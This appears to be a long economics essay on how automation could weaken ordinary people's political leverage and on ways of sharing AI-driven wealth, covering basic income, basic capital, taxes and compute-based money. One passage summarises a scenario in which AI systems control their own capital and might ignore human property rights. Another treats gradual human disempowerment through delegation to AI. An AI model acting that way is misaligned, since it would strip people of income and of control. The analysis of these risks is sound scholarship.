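Suppose the rich can pay each poor person $5,000 a year out of taxes. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth, but the poor would seize the rest and each be $3,000 a year better off. The poor can organise a revolution only in certain years, such as during a slump. The rich will pay in those years, but they have no reason to continue once the danger has passed.

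| Years in ten when revolution is possible | Average yearly payment if the rich keep power | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $4,000 | The rich pay when they have to and keep power |
| 1 | $500 | The rich extend the vote to prevent a revolution |
| 0 | $0 | The poor get neither money nor the vote |

If revolution is possible in one year out of ten, the poor can expect an average of only $500 a year from the rich, so they are better off revolting while they can. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they offer the poor the vote. The poor are the majority and can vote themselves $5,000 every year, which is more than a revolution would bring. Sharing power makes the promise of future payments credible because the rich can no longer stop them on their own.

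If the poor are organised well enough that revolution is possible in eight years out of ten, they do not get the vote, because the rich have to pay them so often that promises of future payments are believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state long before it became fully democratic in 1919.

British history fits the theory well. Riots spread through the countryside in 1830, and a year later the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A sharp economic downturn and rioting in London's Hyde Park preceded the next major reform, in 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for part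 of the increase.

The bottom row of the table shows what Drago and Laine fear for dictatorships. If machines made revolution impossible before people had the vote, the rich would never need to give them the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the result is more hopeful for a country that was already democratic, because people would go on voting for the $5,000 even after they had lost the power to revolt.

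But this follows only because the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that doing so is difficult once political parties exist, yet their account of France includes a counterexample. France had universal male suffrage in 1849, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men the next year, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup in 1851.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) argues that democracy takes money from the rich, which gives them a motive for a coup, and that it is less likely to last in very unequal countries. Suppose the owners of an economy earn 100 baskets of goods a day and pay 20 in tax. If abolishing elections would lose them 40 through strikes and riots, they are better off paying the tax. If machines do the work and police the streets, they might lose only 5. They would probably also gain more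 from a coup, because people without wages would need larger payments and taxes would have to rise to fund them.

In practice, owners might not act together, and some would fear a dictator more than a tax. Even so, automation would make a coup both easier to carry out and more tempting.

### Other reasons democracy arose and lasted

Fear of revolution is only one explanation for democracy. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research to identify the conditions that helped democracies arise and last, and examines how automation would affect each.

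| What helped democracy | What automation could do |
|---|---|
| Growth that narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters | Speed up growth but widen the gap |
| Mass armies, whose soldiers received political rights in return for fighting | Replace soldiers with autonomous weapons |
| Demand for educated workers | Reduce the number of workers that employers need |
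| Faster growth and possibly more innovation than in dictatorships | Let AI innovate equally well in a dictatorship |
| Success in war, due partly to better weapons and more motivated soldiers | Make both advantages less important |
| Better use of information than in centrally planned states | Help dictators process information centrally |

Von Knebel thinks the advantage in using information is the most likely to disappear. The Soviet Union could not process enough data to plan its economy well, but a dictatorship with advanced AI might be able to, and it might even benefit from holding everyone's data in one place.

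The link between war and the right to vote is among the better supported, since European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But when Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960, the men it no longer needed as soldiers kept the vote. A political right can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it, at least while a country still needs people for other things.

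By contrast, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, because countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory concerns riots and mass movements that do not depend on private guns. The disagreement still matters because automation would directly remove rulers' need for soldiers and skilled workers, but if they shared power mainly out of fear, that reason would disappear only if AI made revolt hopeless. It might not, since von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons could spread to groups outside government. That would give citizens back some power to threaten rulers, but it would also arm terrorists.

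Few countries have been democratic for long, so researchers have little evidence to separate these causes. The review does not estimate how likely automation is to end democracy, but it cites a finding that once a democracy starts to become authoritarian, only about one in five avoids a complete breakdown. Economic growth helps to prevent this process from starting but does not help to stop it. An AI boom might therefore do little to protect a democracy already in decline.

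### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose political influence while elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen without anyone planning it. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Each request might be sensible, because the AI's advice would be better than a person's. Eventually, voters and politicians might not understand the decisions well enough to challenge them.

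States that kept people in charge could fall behind rivals that did not. Companies that profited from automation would also have money to spend on influencing policy and public opinion, which could help them block attempts to slow it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems do what their designers want would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

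They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are comfortable and may be richer than today, but have little say in how the economy or government develops. In the absolute case, people cannot secure even basic necessities. The relative case would be hard to notice, because crime might be low, public services good and the economy booming.

There are good reasons to think governments might drift away from what people want, but little evidence about how far they would. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that did not rely on human work. Oil states come closest, and their governments range from Norway's democracy to Equatorial Guinea's dictatorship. Voters could also use AI to understand laws and expose bad decisions, which might offset some of their lost leverage.

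### People whom governments support without needing their work

Hundreds of millions of people, including pensioners and children, already live well without selling their labour. Pensioners can at least vote, but children have even less leverage because they cannot vote, strike or fight. Drago and Laine can explain spending on schools as an investment in future taxpayers, but not why rich countries pay for the care of children who are too ill ever to work.

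A better explanation is that parents and other voters want the government to pay. Most of these voters work or expect a pension funded by people who do, so their wishes might count for less in an economy without workers. But votes count equally whether or not the voter has a job, so a retired person can help vote out a government as easily as a worker can.

A vote matters only if those who lose an election give up power. They usually do, partly because soldiers, police officers and civil servants would refuse to obey them if they tried to stay. Machines that replaced the army and police could therefore be more dangerous to democracy than machines that replaced accountants. If machines did all of a country's factory and office work but people still staffed its courts and security forces, a would-be dictator would need thousands of people to cooperate.

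Soldiers might not always side with the public. Ross notes that oil-rich rulers may spend heavily on their armed forces to keep them loyal, and a government rich in AI revenue could do the same. Still, a ruler would have to keep paying human soldiers for their loyalty and could not be certain of it in a crisis.

*Position* calls on governments to tax AI now, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. Norway's experience supports acting early, since its institutions were in place before the oil money arrived. But a tax law is easier to repeal than a constitution, so people who expect to lose leverage would have more reason to secure independent courts and control over the armed forces than to secure any particular payment.

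### Property without leverage

People who own land or shares can live on the income without being useful to anyone, but only while courts uphold their rights and someone enforces the courts' decisions.

Owners have lost property before when the balance of power changed. The oil companies that dominated the industry until the 1970s had contracts with the countries where they drilled, and they controlled most of the shipping and marketing. As oil grew scarcer and the exporting countries began to act together, almost every exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets. South Korean landowners also lost property in the country's 1949 reform, which redistributed half its farmland when the government feared a communist revolution.

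Automation could make some property more tempting to seize. In the earlier example based on Barnett's argument, the income from an average person's land rose from $17 to $8,350 a day. By then, the land's owner might no longer be able to strike or revolt.

Property rights may last partly because powerful people would own property too and want courts to protect it. They might find it hard to weaken small owners' rights without putting their own at risk. But a government can still single out one group, as the oil exporters did with foreign companies.

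In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider one scenario in which the most powerful owners are AI systems. These systems can do every valuable task better than people, and they control their own earnings. They respect human property, so a human economy continues beside one that AI runs, and each invests in more machines. The AI economy grows faster, and people's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

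Suppose people own 1,000 machines and AI systems control 100. If the human economy grows by 2% a year and the AI economy by 20%, the two are equal in size after about 14 years. After 50 years, people own about 2,700 machines and AI systems control 910,000. This would be relative disempowerment, because people have almost three times as many machines as they started with but only 0.3% of the total.

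By then, taking people's machines would add almost nothing to the AI economy. Taking their land would add more, because the supply of land does not grow and people would still own most of it unless they had sold it. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet could conflict over land, energy and minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights. In that case, the AI would decide people's incomes, which could be zero, and policies for sharing wealth among people would make no difference.

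Growiec and colleagues do not estimate how likely either scenario is. If people remain in control of AI, other people are a more immediate danger to small owners than AI is. Spreading ownership widely could help, because a government that seized most people's shares would be taking them from most of its voters, soldiers and judges. That would deter it for as long as it needed them.

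## Redistribution through cash payments, taxes and shared ownership

Someone who receives $15,000 a year from the government can buy the same things as someone who receives $15,000 a year in dividends from their own shares, but the government benefit is easier to end. It is a transfer, which somebody has to keep paying, and a government can stop it by leaving it out of the next budget. Shares are an asset that the recipient owns, so to end the dividends for good, the government would have to take the shares, and the owners could fight that in court.

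A UBI is a transfer, while universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone an ownership share in productive assets, which pays them an income. Many proposals mix the two. If a government fund owns shares and pays every citizen a dividend, the government has an asset, but each citizen has only a transfer.

### What a basic income would cost

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person. For 340 million people, this would cost $5.1 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. It would be about 16% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

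Much of that money would go back to the people who paid it. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts personal income at roughly 80% of GDP, so a flat 20% tax on it would cover the cost. Someone with the average income of about $75,000 would pay $15,000 and get $15,000 back. Someone on $30,000 would gain $9,000, and someone on $300,000 would lose $45,000. Replacing existing benefits with the payment would make the tax smaller, but people who now receive more than $15,000 in benefits, such as some disabled people, would lose money.

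Owners of capital could not fund the UBI alone today, because it would take almost all of their after-tax profits, interest and rent, which total nearly 17% of US income. If AI doubled the economy and capital received 60% of income, the same payment would cost 8% of GDP, less than a seventh of capital income. But a fixed payment falls behind other incomes as the economy grows. If output per person grew by 10% a year, $15,000 would fall from 16% of output per person to about 2% in 20 years. For this reason, Growiec and colleagues discuss tying a UBI to total output or to the amount of capital.

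The revenue from growth would depend partly on whether people received the gains as wages or as returns on capital. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI adds a percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of Americans as returns on capital. Federal debt ends up 49% of GDP lower than it would have been without AI. If the same people received part of the gain as wages, the reduction would be 94% of GDP, because the United States taxes capital much more lightly than work.

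### Cash trials and Alaska's dividend

Researchers have tested whether people stop working when they receive unconditional cash. OpenResearch, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and employment by 2 percentage points, according to results it published in 2024. In a German trial, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as many hours as the comparison group. In Stockton, California, 125 residents received $500 a month for two years. In the first year, the share in full-time work rose from 28% to 40%, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% among people who did not get the money.

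Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, Mureithi (2026) cites Stockton and Alaska as evidence against the fear that free money makes people idle.

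This is good evidence that modest payments don't make many people give up work, but weak evidence about an economy without wages. Nearly everyone in these studies could still earn, and those in the trials knew the money would stop after a few years, so few had reason to leave a career. The trials were also too small to change prices. If everyone received a UBI and the supply of housing did not grow, landlords could take part of it in higher rents. *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Corinth, 2026) raises a broader concern about inflation. The risk is greatest if the government borrows or prints the money. A tax-funded UBI mostly moves spending from one group to another, and machines could make more of most things recipients want to buy.

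The trials also cannot show how people would feel about never being needed at work. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which 12,000 Americans imagined that robots could do almost any job. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad, and more wanted guaranteed public jobs (39%) than a universal payment (31%).

### Why the owners of machines might receive most of the income

A payment that lasts needs a source of income that lasts. In their survey of policies, published in September 2026, Growiec and colleagues try to work out where income would go as AI improves. They assume that production needs machines to act and instructions to tell them what to do:

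Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output, and K is physical capital, which includes buildings, robots and computers. H is human thinking, and AI is software, excluding the computers it runs on. G combines H and AI into instructions. Machines and instructions are complements, like the links in Jones's chain.

Growiec and colleagues then compare three cases:

- **AI as a tool.** AI only helps people think. Software becomes plentiful while human thinking stays scarce, so in the long run people and the owners of machines divide nearly all the income.
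- **Partial automation.** AI does some essential tasks alone, and people move to the rest. The owners of AI may do well for a long time, but people's work eventually becomes the scarce input again.
- **Full automation.** AI can supply all the instructions. Because anyone who has the software can copy it onto another computer, machines become the scarce input, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

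A simple formula shows why income goes to whatever is scarce:

output = 2 ÷ (1/machines + 1/instructions)

The table assumes that there are 100 machines, that AI gives all the instructions and that competition sets prices. Output and incomes are measured in baskets of goods.

| Instructions | Output | Income of machine owners | Income of software owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
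| 900 | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| 9,900 | 198 | 196 | 2 |

When instructions are plentiful, one more adds almost nothing, so nobody will pay much for it. A 50% tax on AI services raises 25 baskets in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, while the same tax on income from machines raises 25 in the top row and 98 in the bottom row. The survey's main objection to a "token tax", a charge on each small piece of text (token) that a language model reads or writes, is that it would bring in less and less. Such a tax could still work well at first, since a few companies own most AI.

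The survey's conclusions for a fully automated economy are:

| Policy | Spreads ownership of capital | Narrows income gaps |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Yes | Yes |
| UBI paid for by a capital tax | No | Yes |
| UBI paid for by a consumption tax | No | Yes, but less |
| UBI paid for by a tax on AI use | No | No |

A 100% tax on income from capital, shared equally, would give everyone the same income as equal ownership would. But a small group would still own the machines and have a strong incentive to hide profits, move abroad and lobby for universal basic income (UBI) to grow more slowly than the economy. Under universal basic capital (UBC), people's income rises with the amount of capital without a new decision by parliament.

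The case against taxing AI use depends on the assumption that software becomes cheap. If a few companies kept the best models secret and charged high prices for them, the tax would keep bringing in money. The survey also leaves land and energy out of its equations. If Barnett is right that land will be scarcer than machines, much of the income will go to landowners, and people who own shares only in robot companies won't receive it. A UBC scheme would therefore be safer if it held many kinds of assets.

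### Taxing consumption first and capital later

Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when labour's share is 10%. US taxes of all kinds now total about 25% of GDP.

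Korinek and Lockwood would have governments rely mainly on consumption taxes as wages shrink, because these taxes do not discourage investment. Suppose an investor has $1,000 that can earn 10% a year. With a 25% tax on purchases, the money buys $800 worth of goods today or about $2,075 worth in ten years. The tax takes a fifth either way, so the investor gains the same percentage by waiting as without the tax. A 50% tax on returns would cut the total after ten years from $2,594 to $1,629, giving the investor a reason to spend the money now instead of investing it in machines.

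A consumption tax also reaches existing fortunes when their owners spend them. If nobody earned wages, a government could in theory make everyone's consumption almost equal by setting an extremely high consumption tax and sharing out the revenue. In practice, people would evade it or make more things at home. Even the $15,000 UBI would need a tax of about 24% on all consumption, on top of existing taxes. Recipients would pay it too, so if shops passed on the whole tax, the $15,000 would buy only about $12,100 worth of goods at today's prices.

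Korinek and Lockwood are more favorable to token taxes than Growiec and colleagues are, but only when households pay them. A tax on a household's AI tutor, for example, is a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses because taxing the AI that a factory uses makes production more expensive.

Consumption taxes have a weakness, which is that rich people can postpone them. With a 25% tax on purchases, an owner who earns $10 million and spends $1 million of it, including the tax, pays $200,000, or 2% of that year's income. Someone who spends everything they earn pays 20%. If AI systems, or a few owners who already had all they wanted, reinvested nearly all their income, the tax would miss most of the economy.

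For that situation, Korinek and Lockwood propose a yearly tax on AI's capital. They compare the capital to a growing tree and ask how much people should harvest. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how much people prefer income now to income later, and comes to about 4%. Suppose AI systems own 1,000 machines, and the number would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A 4% tax gives people 48 machines' worth of income in the first year, and the stock still grows by 15% a year. A 15% tax gives them 180 in the first year but slows growth to 2%. After about 11 years, the lower tax brings in more each year. If people are less willing to wait, the best rate in a similar example is about 11%.

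The calculation assumes that a government can collect the tax. An AI system that owned all the economy's capital would have far more resources than the tax office, so whether anyone could enforce the tax might matter much more than the rate.

### Arguments over taxing capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argues that governments should tax capital itself, at rates that rise with wealth. In a fully automated economy, people could no longer catch up with the rich by working, so small differences in saving would grow into large differences in wealth. If two equally rich families earned a 20% return, and one reinvested all of it while the other spent a quarter, the first would be more than eight times as rich as the second after 50 years. Trammell would rather spread ownership of capital than just the income from it, because ownership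 also brings power.

Taxing inheritances is a good place to start. Roughly half of what people leave to their heirs is money they expected to live to spend, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. Trammell also expects redistribution to become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

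Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that taxing capital hurts workers as long as production needs workers. Take the formula from the strike example, in which 40% of output goes to the owners of machines and 60% to workers. Suppose the economy makes 100 baskets and savers invest only if they earn 5% after tax. With a 50% tax on returns, machines have to earn 10% before tax, so investors let the number of machines shrink until they do. Output eventually falls to 63 baskets and wages fall from 60 to 38. The tax raises about 13 baskets, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of it.

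This is a strong argument against a heavy capital tax today. It is much weaker for an economy like Restrepo's, where changing the amount of compute would not affect wages. Albrecht doubts that the economy will reach that point, partly because fast progress makes equipment obsolete sooner and therefore less profitable to own. If labour's share of income stopped falling at, say, 30%, a government that had already imposed Trammell's tax could have cut wages that people still relied on.

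Korinek and Lockwood offer a partial solution, which is to tax returns above what investors need. Economists call this excess a rent, and taxing it does not discourage investment. If a chip company would build a factory for a 10% return and expects 40%, the government can tax much of the other 30 points without losing the factory. Rents are hard to measure, because a 40% return may also be the reward for a risky investment that fails for most companies.

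Owners can also take their capital elsewhere. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor can put all new investment in the other country, without shipping any machines abroad. At a 5% return, the other country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take no more than a year. Robot factories would also be easier to build anywhere, since they would not need skilled workers nearby.

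Governments could agree on a common tax, but each would gain by undercutting the others. Today's tax havens stay small because they have few workers. A haven full of robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Garman that would reduce this problem by basing companies' contributions to a UBC fund on their sales within the country. A company that moved its robots abroad would still have to contribute if it wanted to sell in that country. The proposal gives a large, rich country more power than a small, poor one.

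### Countries that own little AI

If foreigners own the machines and send the profits abroad, the government has little left to tax and redistribute. In Growiec and colleagues' equations, this outflow has the same effect on local people as AI systems keeping the profits for themselves. It can even reduce measured inequality, because the country's own rich lose income too.

Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones, on average, for the past 75 years, largely because investors and governments could bring modern equipment to workers who had lacked it. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace the workers. Minerals and land would not make up for the lost growth soon, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek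 (2026) calls the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the challenge.

Such a country could buy foreign AI shares now, but poverty limits how many. Suppose output is $2,000 a person and the government invests 2% of it every year for ten years. Each person's stake would then be worth $400, not counting any return. If that stake grew tenfold and paid out 4% a year, it would provide $160 a year. This would help, but most people could not live on it, so many countries would depend on transfers from foreign governments, whose voters have no obligation to support them.

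### Who would keep the payments going

Transfers can shrink even where recipients can vote, as happened in Alaska. The state's constitution protects the oil fund's principal but not the dividend paid to residents. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 a person to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but the dividend in 2025 was $1,000.

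The principal is still there, which fits Dynan and colleagues' view that ownership is harder to reverse than a tax rate, which a president and a narrow majority in Congress can change. They add that people may see dividends as their own money rather than a favour. Shareholders also gain when a company avoids tax, they argue, so a public that owns shares benefits from some of the avoidance that reduces its tax revenue.

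How much protection people get depends on who holds the shares. A public fund can spread risk and hire good managers, but the government decides how much it pays out. The same ministers who could cut a UBI could cut the dividend while the state kept the shares. A constitutional rule that fixed the dividend as a proportion of the fund's earnings would prevent a cut like Walker's, but only if judges and officials enforced it.

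Shares in individual accounts are harder to take, but if people can sell them, some will sell when ill or in debt, and their children may inherit nothing. Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to transfer UBC shares or accumulate other people's, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

That rule protects people from losing their shares to a buyer, but not from a government that stops paying. A share that its owner cannot sell, borrow against or vote with is only a promise of income, much like a UBI. If the shares carried votes and ordinary citizens held most of the votes in a robot company, they could replace directors who tried to withhold the dividend. Millions of small owners would have to organise to do this, and the company's machines would have to obey the new directors.

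UBC with voting rights is therefore the best of these options for people who expect to lose the power to strike, provided they get the shares while they can still strike. If recipients had no votes, shares or means of resistance, no payment rule would give those in power a selfish reason to keep paying.

### Proposals in late 2026

US Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require the AI companies it covers to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a fund overseen by a seven-member commission, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs. The Congressional Research Service warned in August that the companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

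*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026), a post that opposes the idea, values the fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,600 per American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get roughly $820, about as much as Alaska's dividend in a poor year. To pay $15,000, the fund would have to be worth 18 times as much. A fund like this would work more like insurance than a basic income, since it would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if AI took over most work. An index fund of listed companies would be weaker insurance, because much of the new wealth is in private firms. According to Trammell's figures, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

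The fund would have voting rights and board seats, so this power would go to the government rather than directly to citizens. President Trump has also discussed public stakes with AI companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves from regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits. This suspicion is reasonable because a government that owned half of an AI company would lose money by restraining it.

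Anthropic's (2026) economic policy framework, published in June, calls for investment accounts for all Americans, starting with young adults and the workers whose jobs AI threatens most. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an account for each newborn. At a 7% annual return after inflation, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, and withdrawing 4% a year would then provide about $135 annually. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts grow too slowly to offset near-term job losses. It lists UBI, public AI funds and taxes on AI use as possibilities if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, but does not yet endorse any of them. If automation reduces workers' leverage, they would by then be less able to demand these policies.

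*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested funding a UBI by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said basic income deserves serious consideration, and that his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption. Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new jobs to appear, a much milder change than one that would make a UBI necessary. Corinth urges the new Democratic Congress in the United States to reject UBI and spend on training and apprenticeships, which help only if employers still need the trainees.

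Altman has moved away from cash payments. Knight reports that Altman said in May 2026 that fixed payments alone would not be enough, and that he now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give people a stake in AI.

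## Income and money based on compute and energy

Altman's universal basic compute is one of many proposals to base people's income, or money itself, on the resources that AI runs on. People often confuse these proposals, which do four different things:

- state prices in compute or energy, as shops now state them in dollars
- back money with compute or energy, so that anyone who holds the money can exchange it for a fixed amount
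- tax compute or energy
- give everyone a share of the compute or energy, or of the income from it

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, one person owns all the generators, which supply 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day. Machines use 10 kWh to make a basket of goods, so the village makes 1,000 baskets a day. The other 99 people do odd jobs for the owner, who pays each of them $10 a day. A basket costs $10, so each of them can buy one, and the owner keeps the other 901.

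| Change in the village | Each of the 99 gets | The owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 basket | 901 baskets |
| Prices and wages are in kWh | 1 basket | 901 baskets |
| The owner pays in notes worth 1 kWh each | 1 basket | 901 baskets |
| A tax takes half the electricity to build a wall | 1 basket | 401 baskets |
| Everyone has an equal claim on half the electricity | 6 baskets | 406 baskets |

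If the village switches to setting prices and wages in kilowatt-hours, a basket costs 10 kWh and a day's wage is 10 kWh, so everyone can buy what they could before. The same is true if people are paid in notes that they can exchange for electricity. The tax makes the owner poorer, but the other villagers get no more baskets unless they receive some of the revenue. If everyone has an equal claim on half the electricity, each person gets 50 kWh a day, enough for 5 baskets on top of the one they earn.

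### The energy certificates of the 1930s

Technocracy was a North American movement that wanted engineers to run the economy. Its plan for replacing money appeared in Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), much of which the geologist M. King Hubbert wrote. Under the plan, engineers would price each item by the energy it took to make, because energy, according to *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), is "the only common denominator of all commodities and services".

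The engineers would add up the energy North America used over a period. They would subtract what it took to run, maintain and expand the economy's equipment and to provide public services and basic housing. Everyone over 25 would then receive certificates for an equal share of the rest, and younger people would get an allowance. In Fezer's example, someone with 13,090 units left spends 23 of them on a pair of shoes.

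People's shares of the certificates did not depend on their work, so in this respect the certificates resembled a UBI. Human effort supplied less than 2% of the energy the economy used, and Fezer wrote that the plan had "no theory of labor 'value'". The certificates would have made people equal because everyone got the same number, not because they were in units of energy. Shops could still have priced shoes in energy if the engineers had given one family nine tenths of the certificates.

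Pricing things by the energy used to produce them also fails for anything scarce. A flat with a sea view may take no more energy to build than one beside a motorway. Both would then have the same price, and somebody would have to decide who got the flat with the view. Fezer accepted that the certificates could not work in a society with scarcity.

Nobody could lend, give away or save the certificates, so they were not quite money. These limits would have prevented theft and stopped anyone from building up a fortune, but they would also have left people with no savings if the engineers treated them badly. People could own only personal belongings, which did not include a car, and a central system would record each purchase and the buyer's registration number, sex and job. Fezer promised "no curtailment" of anyone's purchasing power, but people without savings, property or much work to withhold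 would have had little way to hold the engineers to that promise.

### Musk on energy as currency

The best-known recent version of the idea comes from Elon Musk. In 2022, he described money as a database that helps people exchange goods and services, according to Storyboard18. On a podcast in late 2025, he said that in a future where "anyone can have anything", people would "no longer need money as a database for labor allocation", as quoted in Cryptonewz's *Elon Musk Predicts the Death of Money, Suggests Energy-Based Bitcoin Will Survive*. He went on to say that "energy is the true currency", according to the transcript in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*. In July 2026, he wrote that people would eventually measure the economy in energy and mass, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says Economy Will Be Measured in Energy, Not Money*.

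Energy could plausibly limit what a highly automated economy can produce, but that does not make it a currency. A farming village may depend entirely on rain without using rain as money.

Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, takes Musk's prediction to mean that salaries, savings and investments could become irrelevant within a few decades. That could happen only if nothing people wanted were scarce. But flats with a sea view would still be limited in number, and without money, people would need another way to decide who lived in them. The Cryptonomist (2025) reports that Musk called this future speculative and did not expect it soon.

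Musk also said that Bitcoin is based on energy. Creating bitcoins does use a lot of electricity, but bitcoins are not backed by energy, because their owners have no right to exchange them for electricity.

Musk's best argument is that "you can't legislate energy". A government can create dollars at almost no cost, which can cause inflation, but it cannot create electricity by passing a law. It could still print energy notes for more electricity than its power stations could supply, or refuse to redeem the notes, much as the US government ended Americans' right to exchange dollars for gold in 1933.

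### Kilowatt-hours and chip-hours as money

Good money is easy to divide and transfer, and it holds a stable value. Electricity is easy to divide, since a meter can measure a small fraction of a kilowatt-hour. It is easy to transfer between people on the same grid, but not to someone on another continent.

The main weakness of money based on energy is that it is a poor way to save. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kWh and a battery costs $200 for each kWh it can hold. To save $1,000 as electricity, a person would have to store 10,000 kWh in $2 million worth of batteries. In practice, people would hold a promise of future electricity and would have to trust whoever made it. The promise's value would also vary, because a kilowatt-hour is worth much more on a cold, windless evening than on a sunny afternoon when solar panels produce more than people can use.

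Compute is even harder to save. If a chip stands idle for an hour, that hour of compute is lost. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so someone who stored chips instead would own a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity.

The value of compute money would depend on what the issuer promised. Altman said in July 2025 that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years, according to Fortune (2025). If each note could be redeemed for a fixed amount of AI work and that trend continued, $1,000 saved in these notes would be worth less than $1 after three years.

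A note redeemable for an hour on a particular chip might hold its value better, because improved software lets the same chip do more, but newer chips would compete with it. *Incentive Engineering*, an early paper on markets for computing, argues that the price of processor time varies from moment to moment, while its long-term average follows the cost of adding processors. If the cost of adding a given amount of computing capacity halved every two years, so would the value of the notes.

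This would matter most for debts. Someone who borrowed 1,000 notes for two years would repay 1,000 notes worth half as much, so lenders would charge very high interest or insist on dollars. The issuer could keep the value steady by raising the amount of compute behind each note as compute got cheaper. People would then have to trust the issuer's judgement, as they already trust a central bank's.

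Hours of compute can also differ in usefulness. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) explains that some customers need a long stretch without interruption, while others can stop when someone has a more urgent job. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that companies sometimes rent chips and then find that the storage or network connection is inadequate. The auction market it describes would let customers bid for the combination they need.

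The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* also calls for a financial market in compute, including contracts for future delivery. Such a market could make compute as easy to trade as oil, but it would not necessarily turn compute into money. Oil has had such markets for decades, and people still price it in dollars and do not use it for everyday purchases.

### Selling a slice of compute to buy food

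Altman proposed universal basic compute on a podcast in 2024. According to TechSpot, he suggested that everybody might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. GPT-7 was a hypothetical future OpenAI model. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him describing the attraction as "you own like part of the productivity". Altman was thinking aloud and left most of the details open, including whether people would own any machines.

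How the proposal defines a slice matters most. Suppose a slice is 10 hours of compute a day, which each person can sell for $2 an hour. The $20 pays for $8 worth of food and leaves $12. If compute becomes more plentiful and its price falls to 50 cents an hour, the person gets only $5 and cannot afford the food.

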